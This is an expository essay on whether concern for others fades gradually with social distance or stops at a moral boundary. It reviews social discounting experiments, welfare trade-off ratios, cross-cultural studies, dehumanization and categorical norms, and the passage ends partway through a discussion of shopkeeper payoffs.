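# Social discounting and moral exclusion: does concern for others fade gradually or stop at a boundary?

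## What it means for concern to fade or to stop

Social discounting is the tendency to give up less for someone the more distant that person is. Most people would do more for a sibling than for a colleague, and more for a colleague than for a stranger. Moral exclusion is treating a person or group as outside the set to whom moral rules and fairness apply. Research on social discounting grew out of laboratory studies of choices between sums of money, while research on moral exclusion grew out of a concern with injustice, and the two fields have had little contact. *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) still listed felt closeness as a likely but unexplored influence on how widely people extend moral concern.

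Moral exclusion may be an extreme case of social discounting, in which the excluded person is so distant that concern for them has faded almost to nothing, or it may be a boundary past which different rules hold. Everyday behaviour rarely shows which is true, because a passer-by who cares about a stranger a thousandth as much as about himself and a passer-by who does not care at all will both keep walking. They behave differently only when the stranger has a great deal to gain or lose. The distinction also matters in practice for a computer system that learns human values from records of human choices, which has to give the neglected stranger either a small weight or none.

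### Social distance and the crossover point

Social distance is how close a person feels to another. Researchers measure it by asking participants to imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, in order, and using a person's position on the list, N, as the distance. Number 1 is the dearest friend or relative, but descriptions of number 100 vary. Locey, Jones and Rachlin (2011), in *Real and hypothetical rewards in self-control and social discounting*, told participants to think of "a mere acquaintance", while *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*, a study of unusually altruistic people, gives a stranger as the example. The gap between the two is larger than it looks, because an acquaintance at number 100 is still among the 100 people closest to the participant, out of several billion.

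You then choose between an amount of money for yourself and $75 for the 10th person on your list. The amount for yourself starts at $75 and drops to $65, $55, and so on down to nothing. At some point most people switch and let the other person have the $75. The crossover point is the largest amount a person will forgo so that another receives a fixed sum. If someone keeps $55 but gives up $45, their crossover point is between the two, and Locey and colleagues score it at the midpoint, $50.

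In 2006 the psychologists Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin reported, in *Social Discounting*, that the crossover point falls along a hyperbola as social distance grows:

v = V / (1 + kN)

Here v is the crossover point, V is the undiscounted value of the reward, N is social distance and k is the discount rate, the number that says how steeply generosity falls. For one set of median answers about a $75 gift, Locey and colleagues give k = 0.05. Putting those numbers in:

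| N | 1 + kN | v | v as a share of V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.05 | $71.43 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1.5 | $50.00 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 2 | $37.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 3.5 | $21.43 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 6 | $12.50 | 0.17 |

Most of the fall comes early. Generosity halves by N = 20 (in general, by N = 1/k), then falls by only another $25 over the remaining 80 places.

The curve also never reaches zero. At N = 1,000 it gives $1.47, and at N = 1,000,000 about 0.15 cents. This holds for any positive k, because a fixed sum divided by a finite number is always above zero. But this is a property of the hyperbola, which researchers adopted because it fits answers about people ranked 1 to 100. Nobody has asked participants about their millionth-closest person, and a good fit from 1 to 100 is weak evidence about what happens far outside that range.

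The questionnaire's lowest amounts are also too far apart to distinguish a little concern from none. In the $30 version that Locey and colleagues ran, the amount participants could keep for themselves fell in $5 steps to $0. Participants who would keep $5, but would give the other person $30 when the alternative was nothing, scored $2.50. Only those who withheld the $30 even when giving it cost them nothing scored $0. Someone who would sacrifice at most $4 therefore got the same $2.50 as someone who would sacrifice only a penny. A person who did not care at all would have no preference on the last question and could score either $0 or $2.50.

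### Welfare weights

Dollars are awkward for comparing studies, so much of this field works with a ratio. A welfare weight is how much a unit of another's welfare counts in a person's choice, relative to a unit of their own. Qi, Vul and Powell (2025), in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios*, write the value of an option to the chooser as

u = w_s + λw_t

where w_s is the chooser's own welfare, w_t is the other person's, and λ is the weight. Suppose Alice can take $5 for herself or send $10 to Bob. She sends it if her λ toward Bob is above 0.5 and keeps the $5 if it is below.

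If a dollar is worth the same welfare to both of them, the crossover point converts directly into a weight. Alice is indifferent when v = λV, so λ = v/V, which is the last column of the table. On these numbers, the chooser gives the 10th person's welfare two-thirds the weight of their own and the 100th person's one-sixth. The assumption about dollars is a simplification, and Qi and colleagues say it may not be exactly true in practice.

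A weight can be greater than 1. Locey and colleagues report that many participants in earlier experiments would rather see $75 go to the first or second person on their list than receive it themselves. A weight can also be zero, or negative, in which case the chooser will pay to make the other person worse off. The hyperbola cannot represent zero or negative weights, because when V and k are positive, v is positive at every distance.

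Negative weights appear when researchers ask about people whom participants dislike. Qi and colleagues had participants name ten people they knew, including two adversaries, rank them by closeness, and divide hypothetical payoffs with each. Among the 30 participants in the analysis, the mean weight ran from 0.86 for the closest person to −0.86 for the most distant. At −0.86, a person would give up as much as 86 cents to make someone else lose a dollar. The standard procedure uses a list of the 100 people closest to the participant, which is unlikely to include many enemies, and this may be part of why it produces such a tidy curve.

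### The moral circle and moral exclusion

A person's moral circle is the set of beings that person treats as deserving moral concern. The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the image in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He described altruism widening from family and tribe to nation and race, and argued that it should expand to include every being whose welfare our actions can affect. Crimston and colleagues note that early studies took the image literally and asked participants which beings they would include in the circle and which they would leave out. Other researchers asked participants for degrees of concern.

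Convergence Analysis' *Moral circles*, an essay on how to picture moral concern, separates whether a being counts from how much it counts, and recommends that writers make clear which they mean. It also shows that uncertainty about whether a being counts can look like a belief that it counts less. A person may be sure that human minds matter and think there is a 25% chance that digital minds do. If that person weights digital minds by that probability, digital minds get a quarter of the weight they would get if the person were sure they mattered. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that most of the properties philosophers cite as the basis of moral status, such as sentience, come in degrees, so anyone who wants a sharp line has to explain why it falls where it does.

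Concern can also drop and then rise again as one moves outward. The Convergence Analysis essay describes a hypothetical animal advocate whose concern extends to animals but not to criminals. If people are like this, no single measure of distance will predict whom they exclude.

The usual starting point for moral exclusion is *Moral exclusion and injustice* (Opotow, 1990), which defines it as perceiving individuals or groups as "outside the boundary in which moral values, rules, and considerations of fairness apply". People who exclude others in this way see them as nonentities, expendable or undeserving, and see harming them as acceptable or even just. The definition is deliberately broad, ranging from discrimination at the mild end to genocide at the severe end, so it leaves open whether concern fades or stops. An employer who passes over applicants from some group may still think it wrong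 to rob them, which looks like reduced concern, but genocide is much harder to describe that way.

The term "moral exclusion" is also ambiguous. Olson, Cheung and colleagues (2011), in *Distinguishing two meanings of moral exclusion*, note that some writers use it for the belief that moral principles do not apply to the target, and others for denying people good treatment in the belief that this is morally justified. Someone who thinks a prisoner deserves to suffer fits only the second meaning, because he is still applying moral principles to the prisoner, though harshly. Olson and colleagues found evidence compatible with both kinds in two experiments.

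Dehumanization, seeing or treating people as less than fully human, often comes up alongside exclusion but is a separate idea, because someone can exclude an enemy while believing the enemy to be entirely human. Crimston and colleagues describe dehumanization as one thing that can shrink a moral circle. When others appear to lack warmth, emotion or higher thought, people may become less willing to defend them against mistreatment.

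### Four meanings of "threshold"

People who say that concern has a threshold can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others. Choices can also show a threshold when the weights behind them have none. A person who follows the hyperbola exactly, with k = 0.05, and must choose between $5 for themselves and $10 for someone else will give to everyone nearer than number 20 and to nobody beyond. An observer who asked only that question would report a sharp boundary, even though the weights decline smoothly. Any all-or-nothing choice can turn a smooth decline into a cutoff in this way. To find a threshold in the weights, a researcher has to vary the stakes and see whether the cutoff moves.

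A sudden drop in weight is the mildest real threshold. Two people feel equally close, yet some further fact about them gives one a weight of 0.4 and the other 0.1, though both still count. Kinship may work like this. Rachlin and Jones (2008), in *Altruism Among Relatives and Non-Relatives*, found that people gave up more for relatives than for non-relatives at the same social distance. This generosity beyond what felt closeness predicts is the kinship premium.

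It is a stronger claim to say that a person gives someone else's gain zero weight than to say that the weight is very small. With a weight of 0.001, a person will give up $1 once the other stands to gain more than $1,000, but with a weight of zero they won't give it up for any gain. An experiment can test this by raising the benefit, but it has to stop somewhere, so a participant who never gives has shown only that the weight is too small for the largest benefit offered to justify the cost.

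People may also refuse to trade something at any price. Psychologists call such things protected values, and *Protected Values* (1997) traces them to absolute rules about actions, which tend to be insensitive to quantity. In a typical question, researchers ask whether any benefit would be great enough to make it acceptable to cause the extinction of a fish species. Such a refusal can look like a zero weight, since changing the numbers has no effect in either case, but the two can lead to opposite choices. A person who gives a stranger zero weight would let the stranger come to harm for a dollar, while a person with a rule against it would refuse a million. The person with the rule might still have a crossover point of only $12.50 for the same stranger. No finite λ describes that refusal, because any finite λ implies a price.

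Finally, the weight can turn negative, so that the other person's loss becomes a gain. The weight can pass through zero gradually and still change behavior abruptly. Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, let people harm anonymous others at no cost to themselves and without the victims knowing, and most participants either did no harm or did the most they could. When harm is free, the formula above implies maximum harm for any negative weight, whether −0.01 or −1, so this split doesn't show that there are two distinct kinds of people.

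### Three views of exclusion

On the gradual view, exclusion means giving someone's welfare a very small weight on the same scale used for everyone else, so a large enough benefit to that person should still draw some sacrifice. On the boundary view, exclusion puts someone in a different category, so a larger benefit to them should make no difference. On the two-part view, one process determines whether someone counts and another determines how much, so it should be possible to change who counts without changing how steeply concern falls among those who do.

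Defenders of the gradual view can give up the hyperbola and accept the kinship premium, and even negative weights, as further influences on a single scale, though every addition makes the view harder to refute. The two-part view requires a model that sorts recipients into those who count and those who do not, and having two parameters is not enough. *Social discounting of pain* supports a model in which altruism depends on a discount over social distance and on a separate "altruism factor" that distance does not affect, but that factor describes how altruistic the chooser is in general, not which recipients count.

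### Giving, obligation and moral worth

Researchers measure several kinds of concern, although the discussion so far has treated it as one thing. They measure whether people give up money, feel obliged to help, or judge that a being has moral worth. Opotow, as Crimston and colleagues report, treated moral inclusion as a set of attitudes: that fairness applies to someone, that one would share community resources with them, and that one would make sacrifices for their well-being. Plenty of people think fairness applies to distant strangers but would sacrifice very little for them.

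Choices about money also reflect motives other than concern for the recipient. Qi and colleagues describe the welfare weight as the sum of several social forces, including norms, reputation and direct care for the other person. In their data, many answers clustered at a weight of 0.667, the setting that paid both people the same amount. Those participants probably wanted an equal split, which the task recorded as a welfare weight.

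Judgments of moral worth and obligation can differ even within one questionnaire. The Moral Expansiveness Scale asks participants to place beings in zones of moral concern. Its outer zone is for beings that deserve minimal concern and standing but to whom the participant has no personal moral obligation. A curve for obligation could therefore reach zero at a distance where the curve for moral worth is still above zero.

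## The gradual view: exclusion as a very small weight

The case for the gradual view starts with a single curve that describes how much people will give up for everyone from their closest friend to a near-stranger. The curve has no visible boundary between person 1 and person 100, so perhaps there isn't one further out either.

### One curve from a best friend to a stranger

*Social discounting and delay discounting* (Rachlin and Jones, 2008) followed up the original experiment in *Social Discounting* with three more, usually with the same $75. The first again produced a hyperbola, and Locey and colleagues report that every participant eventually switched to giving as the amount for themselves shrank. When the researchers estimated V as well as k from the data, V was between $80 and $90. This is above the $75 at stake and consistent with the weights above 1 that many people give to those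 closest to them.

Participants may have excluded some people on the list, because anyone who switched only at the last question, where giving cost nothing, could still have given the other person a weight of zero.

*Social Discounting under Risk* (Jin, Pei and Ma, 2017), a Chinese replication, gives better evidence about the most distant people. It analysed the choices of 59 students at Zhejiang University. The experimenters described person number 100 as someone the participant had neither positive nor negative feelings about, such as a random stranger. Participants could take 130 yuan and have the other person get 130 as well, or take between 130 and 290 yuan for themselves alone. The experimenters then paid out a small fraction of one randomly selected choice. The table gives the average amount forgone at each distance when the payoffs were certain, next to the values of the fitted hyperbola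 (k = 0.044, V = 135 yuan).

| Social distance | Average forgone (yuan) | Hyperbola (yuan) | Forgone as a share of 130 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 132.1 | 129.4 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 123.6 | 124.2 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 107.9 | 110.9 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 94.6 | 94.1 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 47.5 | 42.5 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 23.3 | 25.2 | 0.18 |

The curve fits closely (R² = 0.995), but this is less impressive given that it has two adjustable parameters and was fitted to only seven averages. The bottom row is more useful. Participants gave up an average of 23 yuan so that a stranger could have 130, a weight of about 0.18. The American curve with k = 0.05 gives person number 100 a similar weight, 0.17. The Chinese average is more than four standard errors above zero, so at least some participants gave something up for strangers, but it doesn't show whether everyone gave a little or a few people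 gave a lot.

Most of the American answers were about hypothetical money, which people can give away without losing anything. To check whether this mattered, Locey and colleagues asked 40 students to bring the postal addresses of numbers 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 on their lists. For half the students, the experimenters drew one choice at random and mailed the money. The fitted k was 0.065 with real money and 0.052 with hypothetical money. The difference was so small relative to the spread that the researchers estimated they would have needed about 1,400 people in each group to detect it. This supports trusting the hypothetical answers about friends, but it is weaker evidence about strangers because the list of addresses stopped at number 20.

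The third experiment in *Social discounting and delay discounting* also supports the gradual view. People discount delayed rewards along a curve of the same shape as the one for social distance. Rachlin and Jones used each participant's two curves to predict how that person would trade a delayed reward for themselves against an immediate one for somebody else. For example, someone with k = 0.05 for social distance and a rate of 0.01 per day for delay would give up $37.50 for number 20 to have $75 today. They would also value $75 for themselves in 100 days at $37.50, so they should be indifferent between the two. The predictions matched the shape of the actual trade-off. This is what one would expect if people value benefits to others on the same scale as benefits to themselves, and it is harder to reconcile with the idea that they apply a separate set of rules to other people's gains.

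The second experiment fits less comfortably. Social discounting got steeper as the reward got larger, whereas delay discounting got shallower. On the gradual view, a large enough benefit should draw a sacrifice for anyone, and steeper discounting works against that. Suppose k rises in proportion to the reward, so that k = cV. Then

v = V / (1 + cVN)

and as V grows, v approaches a ceiling of 1/(cN). If k is 0.05 at $75, the ceiling for number 100 is $15. The chooser would give up $12.50 for that person to have $75, $14.97 for them to have $7,500, and never as much as $15. A researcher who asked only about $20 sacrifices would see a refusal at every benefit and might report that the chooser had excluded number 100, when the chooser would happily give up $10.

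Proportional growth is only an illustration, and part of the effect may be unrelated to concern. The second thousand dollars is usually worth less to a person than the first, so a ratio of dollars can fall while the ratio of welfare stays the same. Even so, the effect means that a test for exclusion has to vary the cost as well as the benefit.

### Public goods, organ donors and friends

If k measures how much people care about others, it should predict what they do in other settings. In *Delay, Probability, and Social Discounting in a Public Goods Game*, Jones and Rachlin asked participants how much of a $100 endowment they would put into a common investment. People with shallower social discounting contributed more, and a second experiment gave the same result. Delay discounting didn't predict contributions in either experiment, even though people with steep delay discounting also tended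 to have steep social discounting. So patience alone doesn't explain the link between social discounting and contributions. Locey and colleagues mention that women who quit smoking during pregnancy had shallower social discounting than those who kept smoking.

People who have made rare, large sacrifices for others provide a tougher test. In *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* (2023), Shawn Rhoads, Abigail Marsh and colleagues studied 347 such people, with 207 ordinary adults as controls. The altruists were 132 people who had given a kidney to an anonymous stranger, 68 who had given one to a particular person, 55 bone marrow or stem cell donors, 53 humanitarian aid workers, 27 people with a medal for risking their lives in a rescue, and 12 liver donors. A discounting task with seven distances and nine choices at each was completed by 217 of the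 altruists and 58 of the controls.

The researchers fitted a hyperbola with a separate k for each group and reported differences from the controls in log k, adjusted for age and sex. The last column gives those differences as ratios, assuming the logarithms are natural.

| Group | Difference in log k | 95% interval | k as a multiple of the controls' k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liver donors | −1.93 | −3.48 to −0.38 | 0.15 |
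| Kidney donors (to a stranger) | −1.33 | −2.24 to −0.43 | 0.26 |
| Humanitarian aid workers | −1.17 | −2.10 to −0.23 | 0.31 |
| Kidney donors (to a particular person) | −0.97 | −1.84 to −0.10 | 0.38 |
| Heroic rescuers | −0.72 | −2.18 to 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Marrow donors | −0.63 | −1.61 to 0.35 | 0.53 |

If an ordinary person has k = 0.05, someone whose k is 0.26 times as large gives person number 100 a weight of 0.43 instead of 0.17. This extra concern for strangers doesn't seem to harm close relationships. In *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*, researchers asked the people closest to living kidney donors about their relationships with the donors and found no sign that those relationships had suffered.

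These results don't consistently link shallow discounting to having helped a stranger. The intervals for rescuers and marrow donors include zero, even though marrow donors also gave to strangers, and people who gave a kidney to a specific person discounted less than controls. The participants who had helped someone all took the task afterwards, and donating a kidney may change how generous a person thinks they are. The researchers also fitted the same type of curve to every group, so comparing values of k can't show that the curve is the right one.

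A defender of the gradual view could argue that if the difference between an ordinary person and someone who gives a kidney to a stranger is largely a matter of degree, then perhaps the difference between an ordinary person and someone who excludes strangers is too. But a high discount rate, k, doesn't fit the many people who exclude outsiders and are devoted to their families. To reduce the weight on the 100th-closest person to 0.002, k has to be about 5, which leaves a weight of only 0.17 on the closest friend and so describes someone who cares about almost nobody.

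The other way to get a tiny weight is to keep k at 0.05 and make the distance enormous. A weight of 0.001 would then apply to someone ranked about 20,000th in closeness. That could describe a villager on another continent, but people also exclude neighbours and co-workers, whom they know much better. The gradual view therefore needs some factor besides distance to explain why those people get so little weight.

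Experiments with real friends also suggest that the drop from friend to stranger can be modest. Leider, Möbius and colleagues (2009), in *Directed Altruism and Enforced Reciprocity in Social Networks*, ran online experiments in large social networks and found that people gave friends 52% more than randomly selected strangers, so a stranger got about two-thirds of what a friend got. On the k = 0.05 curve, by comparison, number 100 gets about a fifth of what number 5 gets. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, and a random member of one's own network is probably less of a stranger than most people are.

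Friends might get more because they can return the favour. In an earlier version of the paper, Leider and colleagues report that people gave friends at least 50% more than strangers even when decisions were anonymous. When decisions weren't anonymous, transfers to friends rose by a further 24% relative to strangers, but only in games where giving increased the players' combined payoff. The prospect of repayment therefore explains only part of why friends receive more. People also varied widely in how much they gave, regardless of the recipient.

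### A single number for each person

John Tooby, Leda Cosmides, Andrew Delton, Daniel Sznycer and other evolutionary psychologists developed the theory of welfare trade-off ratios, which allows the gradual view to include factors besides distance. A welfare trade-off ratio is the same quantity as a welfare weight, but the theory also claims that the mind actually computes this number and uses it to decide whether to help or harm someone.

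*Cognitive foundations for helping and harming others* (Delton, Jaeggi and colleagues, 2023) describes the computation in two stages. The mind first assesses the other person on many dimensions. It detects a sibling partly from how long the two have lived together and from having seen one's own mother care intensely for that person. It judges how dangerous someone would be in a fight from their size, strength and allies. It estimates their value as a partner from how willing they are to cheat and how long the relationship is likely to last. It then combines these assessments with facts about the situation, such as what is at stake and who is watching, to get one ratio for this person at this moment. It needs a single ratio because it has to make a single decision. For example, a man with a stingy brother has to decide whether to help him, even though kinship and stinginess favor opposite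 choices.

If people base their choices on a precise number, they should switch from keeping to giving at one point and not switch back. Delton and colleagues tested this with 167 students in California and 131 in Buenos Aires. Each made 60 choices about their closest same-sex friend and 60 about an acquaintance, in sets of ten. Only 11 of the 1,024 possible ways to answer a set are perfectly consistent, so random answers would be consistent 1.1% of the time. The Americans were consistent in 83–88% of sets and the Argentines in about 69%. Shuffling all 60 questions made little difference, so the students weren't simply working down the page until they felt like stopping. The average ratio was 0.62 for friends and 0.34 for acquaintances in the United States, and 0.75 and 0.50 in Argentina.

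This is good evidence that something stable guides such choices, but it favours the gradual view over its rivals less than it seems to. A person who has excluded an acquaintance will also be perfectly consistent. Like the social discounting questionnaire, the task is too coarse to separate small weights from none, so a student with a weight of 0.04 would get the same score as one with a weight of zero.

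### How exclusion could follow without a boundary

Suppose the cues add up. The numbers below are invented because, as Delton and colleagues point out, nobody yet knows how the mind weighs kinship against generosity. Everyone starts with a weight of 0.1. A man's brother gets another 0.4 for being kin and 0.2 for past help, which makes 0.7. A stranger stays at 0.1. A second stranger, whom the man takes for a cheat and a rival for his job, loses 0.09 and ends at 0.01.

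The man hasn't sorted the second stranger into a special category. But he will give up a dollar for him only if the stranger gains more than $100, and few everyday favours are that lopsided. If he believes the same things about everyone in some ethnic group, they will all end up near 0.01 together, and his behaviour will look as though he has drawn a line around the group. He can do this while living next door to them and loving his brother, which the discount curve on its own couldn't explain. (Take off 0.15 instead of 0.09 and the weight is negative, which the theory also allows.)

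The gradual view can also account for the attitudes that Opotow described. On this view, the belief that someone is undeserving is another factor that lowers their weight. It may also be an excuse that people come up with afterwards for not helping. Either way, the view makes predictions beyond the one about large benefits. If an excluded person helps the chooser, their weight should rise slightly. Exclusion should also begin and end gradually, as evidence about the person accumulates.

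All of this depends on the mind adding the cues together. If it multiplied them instead, a zero on any one cue would make the whole ratio zero, and no amount of past kindness could make up for it. The mind would still assign one ratio to each individual, as the theory claims, but it would exclude some people completely. So evidence for a single internal number isn't enough to establish the gradual view. Its defenders also have to show that a good score on one cue can compensate for a bad score on another, which the consistency experiments weren't designed to show.

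### Bangladesh and Indonesia

If felt closeness is a basic influence on generosity, it should matter in most places. In *Generalizability is not optional*, Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues (2019) adapted the social discounting task for people in Bangladesh and Indonesia, in settings where literacy was low and resources were scarce. They found no independent effect of social distance on generosity in either country, but did find one among American participants. After several checks on reliability and validity, they concluded that methodological problems alone couldn't explain the result. Tiokhin's 2018 dissertation, *Improving the Reliability and Generalizability of Scientific Research*, presents the study as evidence against the hypothesis that social discounting is universal.

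The analysis looked at social distance alongside the recipient's need and whether they were related to the giver. It found that closeness had no detectable independent effect, which doesn't mean that the villagers treated everyone alike.

The gradual view can draw on the theory of welfare trade-off ratios, in which a person could have a precise weight for everyone they know without those weights tracking closeness. Delton and colleagues found something like this among the Shuar, an Indigenous people of the Ecuadorian Amazon. They asked 73 Shuar adults to make 15 choices, in scrambled order, about a friend, an acquaintance and a sibling. The average ratio was about 0.45 for all three. Yet between 25% and 41% of the sets of choices were perfectly consistent, compared with the 0.05% expected from random guessing.

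Perhaps no one in that study was really distant, since the participants picked the friend, acquaintance and sibling from photographs of people in their own and neighbouring communities. In one fairly large Shuar village, the average resident was related to 47% of the others, so an acquaintance there is different from an acquaintance at the University of California. The study may also have missed a real difference, because the Shuar ratios varied nearly twice as much from person to person as the students' did.

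A smaller study in the same paper did include outsiders. Delton and colleagues asked 23 Tsimane, who live in the Bolivian Amazon, to divide kilograms of rice with two members of their own community, an unknown Tsimane from elsewhere and someone who wasn't Tsimane. They report that people distinguished between categories of recipient in three of the four societies they studied, with the Shuar as the exception. The sample is small, but the result is what one would expect if weights fall with distance and the Shuar study didn't include distant enough recipients.

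Need is the other obvious explanation for giving in a poor village. *The amplifying role of need in giving decisions* starts from Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology, which holds that natural selection favours helping a relative when relatedness times the benefit to the relative exceeds the cost to the helper. A bag of rice is a bigger benefit to a hungry person and a smaller cost to a well-fed one, so need should amplify the effect of relatedness. The researchers reanalysed three social discounting studies and ran a new one. They found the amplification in two samples of American adults recruited online, but not among American undergraduates or among Indian adults recruited online. If need explains the villagers' behaviour, it probably doesn't do so through this mechanism alone.

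The reply defends the claim that everyone gets a weight on one scale, but not the claim that exclusion is the far end of social distance. If generosity in a Bangladeshi village doesn't fall with social distance, then distance doesn't explain whom the villagers exclude.

### Not knowing what others value

Low giving may not reflect low concern. People know what $100 is worth to them but can only guess what it is worth to somebody else. If they dislike risk, they may favour themselves and people they understand, even if they care about everyone equally. Chakraborty and Henkel (2024) call this uncertainty about others "interpersonal uncertainty" and designed a study to isolate it in a preliminary paper, *Interpersonal Uncertainty as the Origin of Differences in Moral Behavior*.

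In the ordinary version of their task, participants split $100 in gift cards between someone who shared their interests, politics or religion and someone who didn't, and on average gave $62 to the person from their own group. In the other version, nobody received the gift cards. The experimenters had already measured how much each recipient would pay for $100 in gift cards, and they paid the participant the sum of those two values, each weighted by the share the participant had assigned to that person. Favouring one's own group out of loyalty makes no sense here, because the recipients get nothing either way. Participants still assigned $60 to the person from their own group.

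Risk aversion can produce a split like this. Suppose a participant expects both recipients to value the cards equally on average, but could easily be wrong by $20 about the one from their own group and by $25 about the other. If the two errors are independent, the safest split is

25² / (20² + 25²) = 0.61

so the participant puts $61 on the person they understand better.

The results for selfishness were even closer. When participants divided $100 between themselves and a randomly matched person, they kept $68.05. When their choice affected only their own pay, and the other person's valuation counted as much as their own, they assigned themselves $67.02. The two decisions were strongly correlated across participants (r = 0.71). Participants seem to have followed the incentives in the second version, rather than misunderstanding it and dividing money as usual, because in the group experiment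 they switched to favouring the outsider when Chakraborty and Henkel made the outsider's valuation count for more.

This makes it hard to infer a welfare weight directly from a person's choices. People may give less to strangers partly because they know less about them, not only because they care less. If so, telling people what a stranger needs might increase giving without changing how much they care.

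But uncertainty doesn't remove the need for a weight. In one of Chakraborty and Henkel's own comparisons, participants took only $40.57 of the $100 for themselves when the other person had earned it, but assigned themselves $55.08 in the matching version with no recipient. Something besides uncertainty, presumably a sense that people should keep what they earn, reduced the amount they took by about $15. Uncertainty also can't do much to explain the severe exclusion that Opotow had in mind, since a guard who withholds water from a prisoner knows the prisoner wants it.

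Uncertainty also can't fully explain why people give up so little for those at the far end of the discount curve. With k = 0.05, people will give up only $12.50 for number 100 to have $75. If they cared about that person as much as themselves, and ignorance explained the whole gap, they would have to think that $75 does an acquaintance no more good than $12.50 does them. People are unlikely to be that unsure about what money is worth to someone else. Giving probably falls with distance partly because people know less about distant others, but at the far end most of the fall looks like a fall in concern.

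## The boundary view: exclusion as a change of category

People who would give up very little for a stranger usually still think it would be wrong to rob him. On the boundary view, a person who excludes the stranger drops that belief too, which is a different kind of change from caring about him less. Two separate arguments support this view. The psychological argument is that people sort others into kinds and apply moral rules only to some of them. The social argument is that people can't enforce a shared rule about whom to shun or protect unless the rule depends on a clear category. This second argument could be right even if each person's private concern for others faded gradually.

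### A circle with an edge

The metaphor of a moral circle suggests a line between those who count morally and those who don't. Singer's history of the circle fits this, because people are either inside or outside a family, tribe or nation. If he is right, each expansion let in a whole class of people at once.

But Singer's argument doesn't require a sharp line. He mostly argues that people draw it in the wrong place, and he compares the preference for one's own species, which he calls speciesism, to racism. Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *When development constricts our moral circle*, draw the circle as three nested rings but say they aren't committed to moral concern coming in discrete levels. So the image of a circle is, on its own, weak evidence for a sharp boundary.

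Susan Opotow's account depends more heavily on a boundary. She would call people excluded when nobody considered their needs at all, not when their needs were considered and judged less important. Suppose a city in a drought cuts off water to a poor district so that the hospital can keep running. If the officials weighed the district's needs and decided that the hospital's were greater, they treated the residents harshly but didn't exclude them. The residents lose the same water if it never occurred to the officials that they had a claim to it, but in that case they have been excluded.

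According to Opotow, mild exclusion can be a failure to notice undeserved suffering. This is harder for the gradual view to explain than severe exclusion is. Someone who has never thought about the workers who make his shoes gives them no weight, but after reading one article about them he may give them as much as he gives any other stranger. His weight for them would jump from zero to perhaps 0.1 without passing through the values in between. A defender of the gradual view can answer that this person always gave such people a weight of 0.1 and only lacked the information to apply it.

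Opotow also says that exclusion is brought on by conflict and by feeling no connection to the other person. Both come in degrees, which is compatible with a boundary because gradual causes can have abrupt effects, as when water cools gradually and then freezes.

### Subhuman essences

The philosopher David Livingstone Smith gives a reason why the change might be abrupt. In *Less Than Human* (2011), he argues that dehumanizers think about people the way most adults think about animals. Most adults will say that a raccoon painted to look like a skunk is still a raccoon, because they assume that something inside the animal, its essence, makes it what it is. Dehumanizers likewise accept that their victims look and talk like human beings, but believe that the victims are rats, lice or some other lesser creature underneath.

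An essence of this kind is all or nothing, and a person's behavior can't change it. In the earlier example, a man takes a stranger for a cheat and a rival, and the stranger's weight falls from 0.1 to 0.01. If that drop is the combined effect of the two cues, a few good turns should bring the weight back up. If the man thinks the stranger is a rat in human form, good turns won't help, and he may even take them as part of the disguise. He will also see the stranger's children as rats, whatever they do. So the two accounts predict different responses when an excluded person behaves well.

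However, attributing a subhuman essence to someone doesn't imply giving him zero weight. Many people make large sacrifices for a dog without thinking it is human. Smith also holds that people rank the kinds, with some animals far below others, so putting someone in a lower category doesn't settle how much he counts.

The philosopher Kate Manne has objected that people who commit atrocities often treat their victims in ways that only make sense for human beings, such as humiliating them and accusing them of betrayal. In later work, especially *Making Monsters* (2021), Smith answers that dehumanizers see their victims as human and subhuman at once, and find them monstrous for that reason. This explains the cruelty better than the view that they see victims only as subhuman, but it makes the boundary less clear because it places victims on both sides.

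### How wording moves the line

In three studies reported in *Expanding the moral circle*, Laham (2009) found that people who decided which entities to exclude from the moral circle ended up with larger circles than people who decided which to include. This suggests that people don't each have a settled boundary, since the wording of a question shouldn't move a settled boundary much.

A simple explanation is that people are sure about some beings and unsure about others. Suppose someone reads a list of 30, is sure that 12 belong in the circle and that 8 don't, and has no firm view about the other 10. If the experimenter asks whom to include, she picks 12. If he asks whom to exclude, she crosses off 8 and leaves 22, so her circle nearly doubles even though she hasn't changed her mind about anyone.

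We would expect this on the gradual view, since people whose concern fades smoothly must still choose a cutoff when asked for a yes-or-no answer, and the wording can easily affect where they put it. But a boundary can exist even if it is blurred. The result would be stronger evidence against the boundary view if a change of wording led people to include beings they otherwise firmly reject.

Laham's other finding gives more support to the boundary view. Participants who had chosen whom to exclude later rated outgroups as more worthy of moral treatment, and the size of the circle they had drawn statistically accounted for the effect. If the circle only summarized existing feelings, the way people drew it shouldn't have changed their later ratings. But participants may just have wanted to be consistent with what they had said a few minutes before.

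### Why a shared rule needs a category

The argument about groups doesn't depend on anyone believing in essences. *Why norms are categorical* (Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues, 2018) begins with the segregated American South, where Black passengers had to give up their seats to white passengers, but no rule made darker-skinned passengers give up their seats to lighter-skinned ones. Skin tone varies by degree, but the rule used a category, which the "one drop" test defined by ancestry. Human rights also depend on a category. They cover every human being, including someone in a coma, but not even the cleverest chimpanzee.

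Hoffman and colleagues attribute this to people enforcing such rules together. In an invented town, two shopkeepers each want to refuse a customer only if the other will too. A shopkeeper who refuses alone loses the sale and gains nothing, and one who serves alone gets a reputation for disloyalty. The payoffs below, from one of the paper's numerical examples, are for the shopkeeper choosing the row.

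| | The other refuses | The other serves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | 4 | 0 |
| Serve | 2 | 4 |

If the chance that the other refuses is x, refusing is worth 4x on average and serving is worth 2x + 4(1 − x), or 4 − 2x. Refusing is better when x is above 2/3. This required level of confidence is p.

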